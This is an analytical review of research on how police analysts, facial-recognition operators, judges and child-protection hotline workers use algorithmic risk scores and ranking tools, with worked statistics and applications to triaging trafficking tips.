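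They might also say that an indicator is weak and still visit all 100, because it is hard to ignore when a victim could be at risk. Automation bias is particularly difficult to detect in interviews, since an officer who follows a wrong result usually doesn't know it is wrong. Selective adherence is difficult to detect for a similar reason, because an officer may sincerely believe she treats every profile alike, yet accept innocent explanations more readily for British women than for migrants.

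The STIM is unusually well suited to comparing what officers say with what they do, because its users have to justify their risk assessments. If forces have kept those assessments, researchers could check whether officers gave less weight to movement after the sessions in which they criticised it. To test whether the STIM improves officers' judgement, researchers could also ask them to assess profiles from closed cases with known outcomes, with the profiles randomly assigned to be assessed with or without it. Closed cases would still leave out the victims police never found, and officers may take more care in a test than in their normal work.

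## Observation of police analysts and officers using AI

Interviews can't reliably show how often people check a tool's output, but researchers can count the checks by watching people work. The main observational studies cover other kinds of police work, such as linking sexual offences and spotting wanted people in crowds, so they apply to trafficking only by analogy. The closest match is a study at Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) of LATIS, a tool that proposes links between serious sexual offences.

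### How LATIS ranks offences

The National Crime Agency's Serious Crime Analysis Section tries to identify offences committed by the same person when there may be no forensic evidence to connect them. Contact officers in every UK police force send the section case files, according to the agency, and the details go into a database that now covers about 37,000 cases. An analyst starts from one offence, called the index offence, and searches for others in which the offender behaved similarly. The behaviour must also be distinctive, because a habit common to most offenders wouldn't help to identify one of them.

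LATIS automates the first search. It gives every other offence a probability, between 0 and 1, that the same person committed it and the index offence, and lists the most likely first. Five coloured cells beside each probability show how much each feature contributed: similarity of behaviour, distance between the locations, time between the offences, difference in time of day and difference in the victims' ages.

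The analyst can also open a behavioural matrix, a table that compares the index offence with selected cases and marks which behaviours occurred in each. The matrix contains no predictions. Analysts used to build such tables by hand, so the researchers treated opening the matrix as a return to the traditional method.

In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, Jessica Woodhams of the University of Birmingham and colleagues describe how six analysts, three of them senior, used the tool in their own workplace on real crime series they did not already know. The screen showed the 20 highest-ranked offences. Four analysts completed three sessions each and two completed two, 16 in total, and sessions typically lasted 75 to 120 minutes. An eye-tracker recorded where the analysts looked, software logged their use of the matrix, and two researchers took notes. The analysts filled in questionnaires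 after every session.

### Where the analysts looked

The analysts looked most often at the case reference numbers, which they needed to find the full records in other databases. They looked next most often at distance and similarity of behaviour, the two features that analysts know best and that contribute most to the score. Partway down the list, they stopped looking at the probabilities but continued to examine distance and behaviour, so the ranking didn't completely determine which cases got their attention.

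Eye-tracking can't show what an analyst thought of a probability, because someone who distrusts it may look at it for as long as someone who accepts it. The tracker also covered only the screen showing LATIS, so it missed any reading of case files on other systems, where analysts may have done much of their checking.

The log of the matrix is more informative. The analysts opened it 279 times, including at least ten times in 12 of the 16 sessions, and nearly always to compare the index offence with a single case. Individuals differed enormously:

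| Analyst | Times opened, by session | Total minutes open, by session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 24, 29 | 6, 17, 21 |
| 2 | 19, 22, 20 | 8, 7, 4 |
| 3 | 29, 22, 22 | 78, 60, 89 |
| 4 | 4, 1, 1 | 47, 0.3, 0.2 |
| 5 | 9, 11 | 7, 8 |
| 6 | 38, 18 | 129, 72 |

The minutes overstate how long people spent reading. Analyst 6 had the matrix open for 129 minutes in one session, longer than a typical session, and presumably did other things while it was open.

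Woodhams and colleagues report that the average time fell from 2.52 minutes in the first session to 1.67 in the second and 1.59 in the third. They attribute this partly to a more complex first case and partly to growing familiarity with the tool. However, these are averages per opening, and two analysts missed the third session. Among the four who completed all three sessions, the average fell from about 2.2 minutes to 1.2 and then rose to 1.6. Most of the initial fall came from analyst 4. The other three showed no clear decline, averaging about 1.6, 1.25 and 1.6 minutes.

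Analyst 4, one of the six, spent 47 minutes with the matrix in the first session but opened it only once in each later session and closed it within 20 seconds. The analyst may have found the other databases more useful or may have come to trust the ranking. Only the second explanation would raise a concern about automation bias, and the log doesn't show which is correct.

### Whether the AI was only a support

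Woodhams and colleagues conclude that analysts used the AI to support their decisions and not to replace established practice. The log shows that most of these analysts examined behavioural evidence as well as the ranking, but not how much the ranking influenced them.

LATIS chose the cases on the list. If the true match had ranked 21st, analysts wouldn't have seen it on the screen, however carefully they compared the other 20. They could search other databases, but the researchers don't report whether anyone found a candidate that LATIS had left out. Triage tools create the same problem with low-scoring tips.

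There was also no condition without AI, so it is unknown whether the 279 openings, an average of about 17 per session, meant more or less checking than usual. If an analyst working by hand would have compared the index offence with 40 cases, LATIS would have more than halved the number of comparisons, but this reduction could not be seen in the log.

The study did not test what analysts do when the ranking fails. The researchers chose series in which at least one linked offence appeared in the top 20, although neither the analysts nor the researchers in the room knew this. The paper also doesn't report which links the analysts accepted or whether those links were correct, so an analyst who opened the matrix 38 times may have made worse decisions than one who opened it once.

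The setting probably also encouraged checking. The participants were volunteers who knew researchers were watching them. Their unit had helped design the tool, NCA staff co-wrote the paper, and the agency provided part of the funding. A stricter test would include some lists with no linked offence and some with a convincing but wrong case at the top, and would compare the analysts' conclusions with those of colleagues who had only the matrix. Researchers could also vary whether the ranking appears before or after an analyst forms a view, as some controlled experiments have done.

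LATIS had one real error, which was accidental. Its radar plot, a chart with a spoke for each of the five features, showed incorrect data, and participants pointed this out. The researchers traced the problem to the algorithm behind the chart and discarded the results for that part of the tool. The participants' objection is the best evidence in the study that analysts were thinking critically about what they saw. But the paper doesn't report how many of them noticed the error, how long it took or whether the chart had already affected any judgements. An incorrect chart is also easier to notice than a missing case. And once the analysts knew one part of the tool was faulty, they may have checked the rest more than they otherwise would have.

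In the questionnaires, the analysts rated LATIS highly for ease of use but disagreed about its usefulness, especially whether it made them more productive. Their ratings rose from session to session, although the tool stayed the same. Such ratings are also a weak guide to performance. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* describes research on Draft One, software from the American company Axon that drafts police reports. Officers felt that it made them more efficient, but the researchers found that it saved no time. Axon disagrees and says agencies saved 2.2 million minutes on 100,000 reports, or 22 minutes each.

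The NCA analysts had also attended a workshop on LATIS and received written instructions. Many users get less preparation. The National Policing Institute (2026) reported that 83% of the police agencies at an American roundtable in April 2026 had formally deployed at least one AI tool, but 44% had given no staff AI-specific training.

### What investigators want from a tool

Before the researchers built LATIS, the analysts asked that it show how it reached its predictions and leave the final decision to them. *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2025) reports similar requests from interviews with 12 investigators in three teams at a British agency about a system still in development. The agency's rules kept the type of crime confidential. They also allowed the interviewers only to take notes, so the published remarks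 are summaries rather than exact quotations.

The investigators wanted speed, but not if it reduced accuracy. One defined accuracy as understanding context the way a person does, which is much harder to measure than the share of correct labels. Participants also asked for a summary of the reasons for each result, a confidence score, a way to make decisions manually, and human checks on the output. One wanted the tool to show when a result was uncertain. In two of the interviews, ease of use mattered most.

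Some of these wishes conflict. One investigator complained that an existing tool produced many false positives. Nowack and colleagues trained several models for the same task to improve accuracy and avoid missing anything important. Suppose each of three models catches 80% of relevant items and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If their errors are independent and the system flags everything that any of them flags, it will catch 99% of relevant items but wrongly flag 14% of the others. Real models tend to make some of the same mistakes, so both increases would be smaller. For confidentiality, the published description omits how the system combines its models.

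The design also relies on investigators to validate the output and correct any bias. Two interviewees were happy to spend time explaining corrections or giving feedback, but they had not yet used the system and might be less willing with a heavy caseload.

### Facial recognition operators in Britain

The requested confidence score could itself be a problem. Fussey, Davies and Innes (2020), in *‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, saw similar scores influence police operators who had been trained to ignore them. They observed trials of live facial recognition by South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police for more than 85 hours. The trials ran from 2016 to 2019, so their error rates are a poor guide to current software, but how people handled the alerts is still relevant.

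The system compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. It gives each pair of images a similarity score between 0 and 1, and issues an alert if the score exceeds a threshold that the police set. Two operators in a van usually compare the images and decide whether officers on the street should stop the person.

The software issued 43 alerts at six London deployments, according to the researchers' table (their text gives 42). In the table, operators judged 27 of the alerts credible, and identity checks confirmed nine of those. Fussey and colleagues see this as a tendency among operators to defer to the algorithm. Some of the other 18 may have been correct, because a person could disappear into the crowd before officers could check.

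The operators rejected 16 alerts, so they didn't follow the software automatically. But officers didn't check the identities of the people in those alerts, so it's impossible to tell whether the operators improved the results. One in three of the accepted alerts was a confirmed match. If five or six of the rejected alerts were also real matches, the operators did no better than chance at telling real matches from false ones.

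In South Wales, the share of alerts that operators accepted depended heavily on the number and quality of the alerts. At the 2017 Champions League final, the system issued 2,632 alerts, and operators judged only 78 credible, or 3%. Many of the watchlist photographs were of poor quality. Across the other deployments, operators accepted 80 of 268 alerts, or 30%. The police had improved the images and upgraded the algorithm, so the later alerts were more reliable, and operators may have been equally careful throughout. A supervisor who looked only at the acceptance rate could wrongly conclude that operators were deferring more to the system.

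The observers also heard how operators reached their decisions. South Wales operators had been told in training to look at the faces and ignore the similarity scores, but they often read out the scores, particularly high ones. In several London cases, a high score was the deciding factor in favour of a stop. A higher score does make a match more likely, so using it isn't necessarily a mistake, but using it instead of comparing the faces is. Some operators also considered the offence for which a person was on the watchlist, which is irrelevant to whether two photographs show the same person.

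When London operators disagreed about whether to intervene, they always decided to intervene, while operators in South Wales did not always do so. London's habit can make a second reviewer add errors instead of preventing them. Suppose two operators would each accept 40% of false alerts, and they judge independently. If one acceptance is enough for a stop, they will act on 64% of false alerts. If both must agree, they will act on 16%, but they will also miss more real matches. The better rule therefore depends on the relative harm of each mistake.

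Time pressure made careful comparison harder. During one deployment in Soho, an operator wanted officers to intercept a man, but the radio and tablet had failed, so the operator ran after him across Leicester Square. A later comparison of the two images showed that the match was false, because the watchlist photograph had moles that the camera image lacked and the eyes were different colours. On other days almost nothing happened for hours, and Fussey and colleagues suggest that a rare alert was tempting to act on partly because it relieved the boredom.

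Bad experiences reduced operators' trust. One operator in South Wales became less trusting after a run of incorrect alerts, while colleagues elsewhere in the city were making arrests with the same technology. In London, operators rejected matches slightly more often overall after they first judged one incorrect. Trust seemed to depend partly on what each operator had happened to see, which may not reflect how reliable the system was.

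The University of Queensland's *Will AI tools make better police officers?* (2026) describes more recent research, unpublished at the time, which suggests that officers have to trust and mistrust AI recommendations at the same time. The article recommends training officers to question the output regularly. The London operators' experience suggests that training also has to cover which kinds of evidence should settle a doubt and what to do when two people disagree.

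Trafficking analysts face a similar task when software matches a missing person's photograph with an escort advertisement. They usually have more time than an operator in a van, and some tools let them check the original material, such as the pages DIG stores. But they may also see a score beside the photographs, and the possibility that a child is missing would give them a strong reason to settle any disagreement in favour of acting.

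### Resistance in American policing and courts

Other officials have tried to keep algorithms from affecting their work. *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2020) draws on fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the tools were PredPol, which Los Angeles police used to forecast where crime would occur, and a risk assessment for defendants awaiting trial. Police officers, prosecutors and judges worried that the technology would limit their discretion and help managers monitor their performance.

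Brayne and Christin identify two ways people resist predictive tools: foot-dragging, in which they use a tool as little as they can, and data obfuscation, in which they make the data about their work less revealing. They argue that the tools move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation instead of removing it.

If trafficking investigators did the same, usage records would be misleading. For example, a labour inspectorate might require staff to open every high-scoring tip. An inspector who distrusted the scores could open each file, close it and carry on as before, and the log would show full use. If managers also judged inspectors by how often high-scoring visits found trafficking, some inspectors might record an unsuccessful visit as inconclusive, and the developers would lose the negative results they needed to correct the model.

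The analysts in the LATIS study had less reason to resist. They had volunteered, their unit had helped design the tool, and the exercise assessed the software's usability rather than their performance. Their willingness to use it may not carry over to an agency that imposes a tool and monitors staff compliance.

### Police records on a Danish officer's screen

Time and organisation also affected the use of POL-INTEL, a platform that the American company Palantir built so that Danish police could search and connect data from separate databases. *The Digital Leviathan* (Karlsson, 2024), a doctoral thesis, relies mainly on documents and interviews with police, Palantir staff and people whom police had often stopped. Karlsson was not allowed to observe routine work on the platform and saw it in use only twice. The research also included public events meant to provoke debate about the platform,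 which may have made some interviewees guarded.

The head of a police dispatch centre told Karlsson that patrols on their way to an address ask who lives there and what they are known for. Staff run a quick search, pass on the answer and take the next call. "We don't have time to go in depth," the head said. Analysts recommend places to patrol, but officers often have to drop those patrols when an urgent call comes in.

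An analyst in a police district described much slower work with the same kind of records. If someone steals a large machine from a building site, for instance, the officer who takes the report might classify it as theft from a building site, a stolen vehicle or an unregistered vehicle. The analyst therefore searches all three categories and may read 500 incidents to find the relevant ones. The analyst knows that the categories are unreliable and has time to allow for it, while a patrol that hears a one-line summary over the radio has neither that knowledge nor the time.

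People who had been stopped described how such summaries could affect them. One man, whom Karlsson calls Nicholas, was carrying his friends' coats outside a nightclub when police searched him and found pepper spray in a woman's extra-small jacket. They charged him with possessing an illegal weapon. For the next six months, he said, officers who stopped his car waited for reinforcements and approached with their hands on their weapons. Before that, a stop had usually involved one car and two officers. He believed the officers' screens showed only a brief note of suspicion, without the circumstances.

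Karlsson had no records of what those officers saw, so the connection is Nicholas's inference, though a plausible one. The platform is less likely to explain why police stopped people. Another interviewee, Ahmed, said police often stopped him in leased cars, whose registration would lead only to the leasing company. He thought officers were responding to his skin colour. If both men are right, the records had a large effect on how police behaved after a stop but little effect on whom they stopped.

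Police can also treat repeated stops as evidence. A senior intelligence analyst told Karlsson that police might assume nobody gets stopped 25 times without a good reason, even if the person has never been charged. An officer who reasons this way treats each earlier officer's suspicion as independent evidence, although previous stops may have influenced it.

*Towards a Sedimentology of Information Infrastructures* (2018) describes a similar effect in an officer who judged a boy to be a pickpocket from the information on her screen. The article argues that a "suspect" label makes suspicion seem more objective, even to officers who know that police databases contain many errors. A trafficking database could create the same problem with a label such as "linked to trafficking", which might refer to a suspect, a victim or a neighbour who once called a hotline. An analyst could check the file, but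 an officer already at the scene might have to act on the label alone.

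## Records of how officials use risk scores in courts, policing and child protection

Watching analysts work can show where they look, but not what they would have decided without the tool. Case records can help show that if officials saw a score in some cases but not in similar ones. Researchers have found or created such records in courts and child protection, mostly in the United States, but none of this research concerns trafficking. Courts also usually learn whether a released defendant came back for trial, an advantage that trafficking investigators lack.

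### A randomised trial with a Wisconsin judge

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, a written promise to return to court. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is meant to inform this decision. It uses age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court and of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and to flag a raised risk of violent crime. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

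Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, tested whether the PSA changed the judge's decisions. Court staff calculated it for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in order of arrival, so prosecutors couldn't choose which scores the judge saw. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The published results cover 1,891 first arrests from the first year, about 40% of the cases enrolled.

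The PSA made almost no difference to how often the judge chose a signature bond: 705 of 943 cases without it and 705 of 948 with it. But this total hides two changes in opposite directions, which appear in the counts that Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, give for the same trial:

| PSA recommendation | Cash bail when the judge did not see the PSA | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
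|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

The judge became more lenient where the PSA recommended leniency and stricter where it recommended cash bail. The judge's decisions agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the PSA and 75.5% of cases with it, a net increase of 5.6 percentage points. A review of research on judges and algorithms (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi 2026, in *Man and Machine*) reports that judges who received the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but that is the agreement rate for cases in which the judge never saw it.

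Imai and colleagues also found hints that the PSA affected men and women differently. Women received signature bonds in 79% of cases without the PSA and 84% with it, while the figure for men fell from 74% to 72%. Only 400 of the arrests were of women, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers found little effect on racial differences.

According to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), the original analysis covers only one judge, so it can't show how much judges vary. That judge alternated between cases with and without the PSA, and could gradually have learned which criminal histories produce high scores. Imai and colleagues found evidence that the PSA in one case did not affect decisions in others, but slow learning over many months would be harder to detect.

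### Counting mistakes when some outcomes are hidden

A change in decisions is an improvement only if the new decisions are better. Ben-Michael and colleagues compare the judge alone, the judge with the PSA, and the PSA alone. Their method needs four quantities for each arrest:

- D(0) is the decision the judge would make without the PSA.
- D(1) is the decision the judge would make with it.
- A is the PSA's own recommendation.
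- Y is whether the person would be arrested for a new crime if released on a signature bond.

A judge can make two mistakes: giving a signature bond (release on a promise) to someone who goes on to commit a crime, or requiring cash bail from someone who would not have committed one. Court records show whether people given a signature bond went on to commit a crime, but not whether people required to post cash bail would have done so on a signature bond. Some of those people were arrested again, but they might have acted differently if the judge had given them a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which outcomes they can see.

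Random assignment gets round part of the problem. The counts from Imai and colleagues show how:

| | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail, Y hidden | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Releases followed by a new crime can be counted directly, and they fell by 1.1 percentage points. The number of unnecessary cash bail decisions in each group is unknown, but the change can be inferred. Let S be the share of all arrestees who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. S is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups, because the case number determined who was in which. The share who had to post bail unnecessarily was S − 52.4% without the PSA and S − 53.1% with it. S cancels when one is subtracted from the other, leaving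 a fall of 0.7 points. Total mistakes therefore fell by a little under 2 points.

That fall could easily be due to chance. A simple calculation from these counts gives a 95% interval for the change in the mistake rate, from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of 5.5. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjusted for the arrestees' characteristics, found no significant change and describe their estimates as relatively precise. The trial makes a dramatic improvement unlikely, but the raw counts are still consistent with five fewer mistakes in every 100 cases, which would be well worth having.

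The PSA alone is harder to assess because no court followed its recommendations automatically. In the 943 cases the judge decided without seeing the PSA, the decision differed from its recommendation 284 times. In 195 of these, the judge gave a signature bond where the PSA recommended cash bail, so Y is known. In the other 89, the judge required cash bail where the PSA recommended a signature bond, so Y is unknown.

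The data still allow a best-case estimate for the PSA, using violent crime as the outcome. Only 36 people with signature bonds in this group were later arrested for a violent crime. Even if all 36 were among the 195, the PSA's recommendation was right in 36 of those cases and the judge's decision in about 159. If none of the 89 would have committed a violent crime, the PSA's recommendation was right for all of them. The PSA was therefore right in at most 125 cases, compared with at least 159 for the judge. Following the PSA every time would have produced at least 34 more mistakes than the judge made.

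This count gives an unnecessary bail decision the same weight as a violent crime, which many people would reject. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested other weights and found that the judge alone did better if an unnecessary bail decision counted at least 0.35 times as much as a violent crime. Below that, the data didn't show which was better. They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and it too required unnecessary bail more often than the judge. Newer models might do better, but they would still lack the information about the person's job and family that the judge heard in court.

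### The same arithmetic for trafficking tips

In trafficking work, labour inspectors don't learn the outcome of tips they don't act on, whereas courts can't observe what would have happened in cases where they do intervene. The method works just as well in this reversed situation. If an agency showed investigators a score for a randomly chosen half of its tips, both halves should contain about the same number of real trafficking cases, T.

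For example, investigators might visit the sites from 300 of 1,000 tips in each half, and find trafficking at 60 sites without the score and 75 with it. If each half contains T trafficking cases, they missed T − 60 without the score and T − 75 with it. The agency can therefore calculate that the score reduced missed cases by 15 per 1,000 tips without knowing T. It would need about 4,400 tips in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

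The calculation assumes that a visit correctly shows whether trafficking occurred. Inspectors can overlook trafficking, and a high score might make them more willing to record a doubtful case as trafficking, as it might in the Brazilian trials. The comparison could also exaggerate the benefit of scores, as it could in Brazil, if teams inspected high-scoring tips instead of tips without scores. Assigning whole offices to work with or without scores would reduce this problem but leave far fewer units to compare.

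Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe another approach, which does not require running a trial. Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail judges who received cases at random but differed in how many defendants they released. The lenient judges' records showed what happened when they released the kinds of defendants whom strict judges jailed. In simulations, the researchers' own algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. The algorithm was much more complex than the PSA, and the simulations assumed that courts would follow it.

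A trafficking hotline could use this design if it passes tips to investigators in rotation. An investigator who follows up 60% of tips will look into many that a colleague who follows up 30% would drop. If the first investigator finds hardly any more trafficking, the extra tips were probably weak. The comparison only works if the two are equally good at recognising trafficking, and it can't be used to assess tips that everyone drops.

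### A larger effect in Utah

A second trial of the PSA had a clearer effect. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, where chance determined whether the judge received the PSA for each defendant. Judges released 23.6% of defendants without cash bail when they received the PSA, compared with 18.3% when they did not.

Almost all of the change came from cases in which the PSA recommended release. In those cases, releases without bail rose from about 20% to 28%. Where the PSA recommended against release, they rose only from about 15% to 16%.

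The Utah judges had more room to become lenient, since they required bail far more often than the PSA recommended, whereas the Dane County judge was already more lenient than the PSA. The Utah judges also had less information, because they held no hearing and decided from the charges, a paragraph or two by the arresting officer and any criminal history they looked up. A score may influence a decision more when there is little else to read. The trial didn't test either explanation, but the second is relevant to trafficking hotlines, where a short tip is often all an investigator has.

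Imai and colleagues conclude that whether more lenient decisions are better depends on how much harm one attributes to cash bail and to crime. The more harm one attributes to bail, the better the decisions made with the PSA look. Based on the paper's tables, about 16% of defendants were arrested for a new crime within two years without the PSA and 17% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

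Imai and colleagues also argue that risk scores measure the wrong thing. A risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released, but not whether bail would prevent it. Bail does some good when a defendant would commit a crime only if released. Other defendants would commit one either way, or only if bail cost them their savings. Bail could therefore help with one defendant and make matters worse with another who has the same risk score. They propose a "triage score" that would account for the outcomes with and without bail, but they have not built one.

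This criticism applies even more strongly to trafficking. One tip might have an 80% chance of involving trafficking but no address, at an employer who often moves his workers, while another has a 50% chance and an exact location. If a raid would free the workers at one in ten trafficking sites like the first and eight in ten like the second, its chance of success is 8% for the first tip and 40% for the second. A score based only on the likelihood of trafficking would wrongly rank the first tip higher. A raid can also leave people worse off, for instance if it leads to their deportation.

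Imai and colleagues needed all the information the judges saw to estimate such effects, and the files contained it. Trafficking investigators often act on telephone calls and conversations that are missing from the files. Agencies also seldom know what has happened to people a year after a rescue, the outcome a triage score would have to predict.

### Recommendations to Kentucky judges

The PSA trials can't separate the effect of a score from the effect of the recommendation attached to it, because judges received both. A policy change in Kentucky made it possible to separate them. The state has used algorithms to assess defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*. In June 2011 it also began to recommend that judges set no money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk, but it did not change how it calculated risk.

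*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared bail decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants before and after a new policy introduced recommendations for them. It used high-risk defendants, who got no new recommendation, to account for other trends. Lenient decisions rose by 50% in low- and moderate-risk cases. The policy also required judges to consider the risk level, so part of this rise came from judges who had previously ignored it. Albright estimated that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for this, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among moderate-risk cases close to the high-risk threshold.

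A further check covered people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, even though the risk level gave judges no new information about them.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation to release someone reduces the judge's blame if that person commits a crime, because the judge can point to the recommendation. The results fit this account, but they would also fit judges who treated the recommendation as an instruction from above or found it quicker to follow. Case records can't distinguish between these motives.

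In slides on the research, Albright reports that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises an earlier version of the work, which found that the racial gap in detention grew both because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more and because individual judges overrode them more often when the defendant was Black.

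This looks like selective adherence, but it isn't proof, because defendants with the same score can differ in ways that a judge sees and the score leaves out. The pattern does show that an agency can introduce the same recommendation everywhere and still widen a gap between groups. An agency that ranks trafficking tips could check for selective adherence by comparing how often staff drop high-scoring tips about different nationalities or kinds of work.

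Albright also cites research by Hausman on American immigration detention, a setting closer to trafficking. After the immigration agency's tool stopped recommending release, the release rate fell by 50%. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so the change in recommendations may not explain the whole fall.

For trafficking tools, these results suggest that a label such as "inspect" or "no action" may affect decisions more than the number behind it. However, the direction of the effect could differ from that in bail decisions. A bail judge's most visible mistake is to release someone who then commits a crime, so a lenient recommendation helps protect the judge from blame. An inspector's most visible mistake is an expensive raid that finds nothing, while a neglected tip usually goes unnoticed. A recommendation to inspect might therefore change behaviour more than a recommendation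 to drop a case, which inspectors could already do at little risk to themselves.

### Sentencing in Virginia

In 2003, Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could keep out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges responded to the score, but found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. The 2019 version of the paper reported that offenders with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores received shorter ones, and that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

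As in Dane County, the total stayed about the same while the people counted in it changed. That was a failure by the state's own standard, because judges had explicit instructions that the score was supposed to reduce prison populations, according to the abstract of a talk by Stevenson (*HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote*, Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2021).

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, an offender's age, marital status, employment and race all helped to predict judges' departures from the score. The first three were associated with lighter sentences than the score advised, but Black offenders tended to receive longer ones.

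Some of these departures may reflect a different aim rather than a mistake. Youth typically raises a risk score, because young people reoffend more, but many judges regard it as a reason for mercy. A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high score may accept the prediction and still think prison would be unjust. Longer sentences for Black offenders with the same score are much harder to explain by any legitimate aim.

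Trafficking investigators also have several aims. An investigator may believe a building site's high score but pass over it to look for a single domestic worker they consider more isolated and in greater danger. In a log that records only "override", this decision would look the same as carelessness or prejudice. Asking for a one-line reason would help, although people don't always know or admit their real reasons.

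Stevenson and Doleac also simulated judges following the score every time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise the result as shorter sentences and less imprisonment, with slightly more reoffending. The simulation assumes that people whom judges imprisoned would have reoffended at the same rate as people with the same score whom judges did not imprison. If judges imprisoned some people because of a warning sign that the score left out, such as a threat made in court, the real increase in reoffending would have been larger. The equivalent assumption for trafficking would be that uninvestigated tips contain as much trafficking as investigated tips with the same score. They probably contain less if investigators choose tips better than chance, but nobody can tell how much less.

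Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research on 62 bail judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. The better judges were less likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of whether someone will misbehave. An average across all judges would hide this difference in skill. Trafficking units are often so small that one or two people make most of the overrides, so an evaluation of a single unit may mainly measure those people's skill.

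Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that there is no sign that judges rely on them too much. The Utah results, published after their review, show a somewhat larger effect. Much of the other evidence is weak. Their review cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, in which Viljoen and colleagues found small falls in imprisonment and reoffending but judged more than half of the studies to be at serious risk of bias. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) warned in a brief on Kentucky and Virginia that the effects "depend crucially on how judges use them", and their later work confirmed this.

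### Domestic violence scores in Spain

Police officers also use risk scores, often with less time than a judge has and while dealing with a frightened person. When someone in Spain reports domestic violence, an officer answers 35 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the aggressor used a weapon or has shown controlling behaviour. A system called VioGén then estimates the risk of another attack.

The AI Incident Database, a collection of reports about harm involving AI, includes the case of Lobna Hemid. In 2022 she told police in Madrid that her husband regularly punched and kicked her. VioGén rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. She went home with no further protection, and her husband later killed her.

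This may have been automation bias, since the police had her account of repeated violence, but a single case can't show whether officers would have judged the danger differently without the software. Regular beatings may be so common among people who report domestic violence that neither the officers nor the software treated them as a sign of exceptional risk.

Records of many cases would be needed to show whether officers notice dangers that the questions miss. For instance, officers might raise 50 of 1,000 low ratings. If 10% of those 50 women were attacked again, compared with 2% of the other 950, the officers would have identified women in more danger than their original ratings indicated. The underlying difference in risk would be even larger if the extra protection prevented some attacks.

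Police protection makes it hard to tell whether a risk score was right, a problem that also arises with bail decisions. If police guard a woman with a high score and nobody attacks her, either the score was wrong or the protection worked. Deaths after low scores are widely noticed, but unnecessary protection is rarely reported. Collections of incidents can therefore help identify ways a system can fail, but not estimate how often it does.

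Trafficking screening has the same weakness when it relies on people's answers. A woman who owes money to her trafficker may deny having any debt, and a score based on her answers will then be too low, however good the model is. An officer who sees her glance at the man by the door before she answers has information that the questionnaire lacks, but this helps the police only if the officer feels free to raise the rating.

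### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

The best evidence on whether staff notice wrong scores comes from an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, a task much like triaging trafficking tips. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses records of welfare, criminal justice and health services to produce a score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that authorities will remove a child from home is 18 or more, the tool marks the call as a "mandatory" investigation, which a worker can decline only with a supervisor's approval.

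The county later discovered that some database searches had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen scores that were too high or too low, though usually not by much. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores shown and with what the workers did. Their data covered 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding calls that the law required the county to investigate. They point out that showing workers wrong scores on purpose would be unethical, which makes accidents like this one particularly valuable.

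The tool changed which calls workers investigated. Among calls that the correctly calculated score would have marked as mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71% after the tool was introduced. The share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the county had enough staff for only a limited number of investigations.

Workers also did not rely only on the displayed score. When it was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, they investigated almost 60% of calls, compared with about 30% of other calls in the same range. Calls that should have been marked for mandatory investigation were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score was displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

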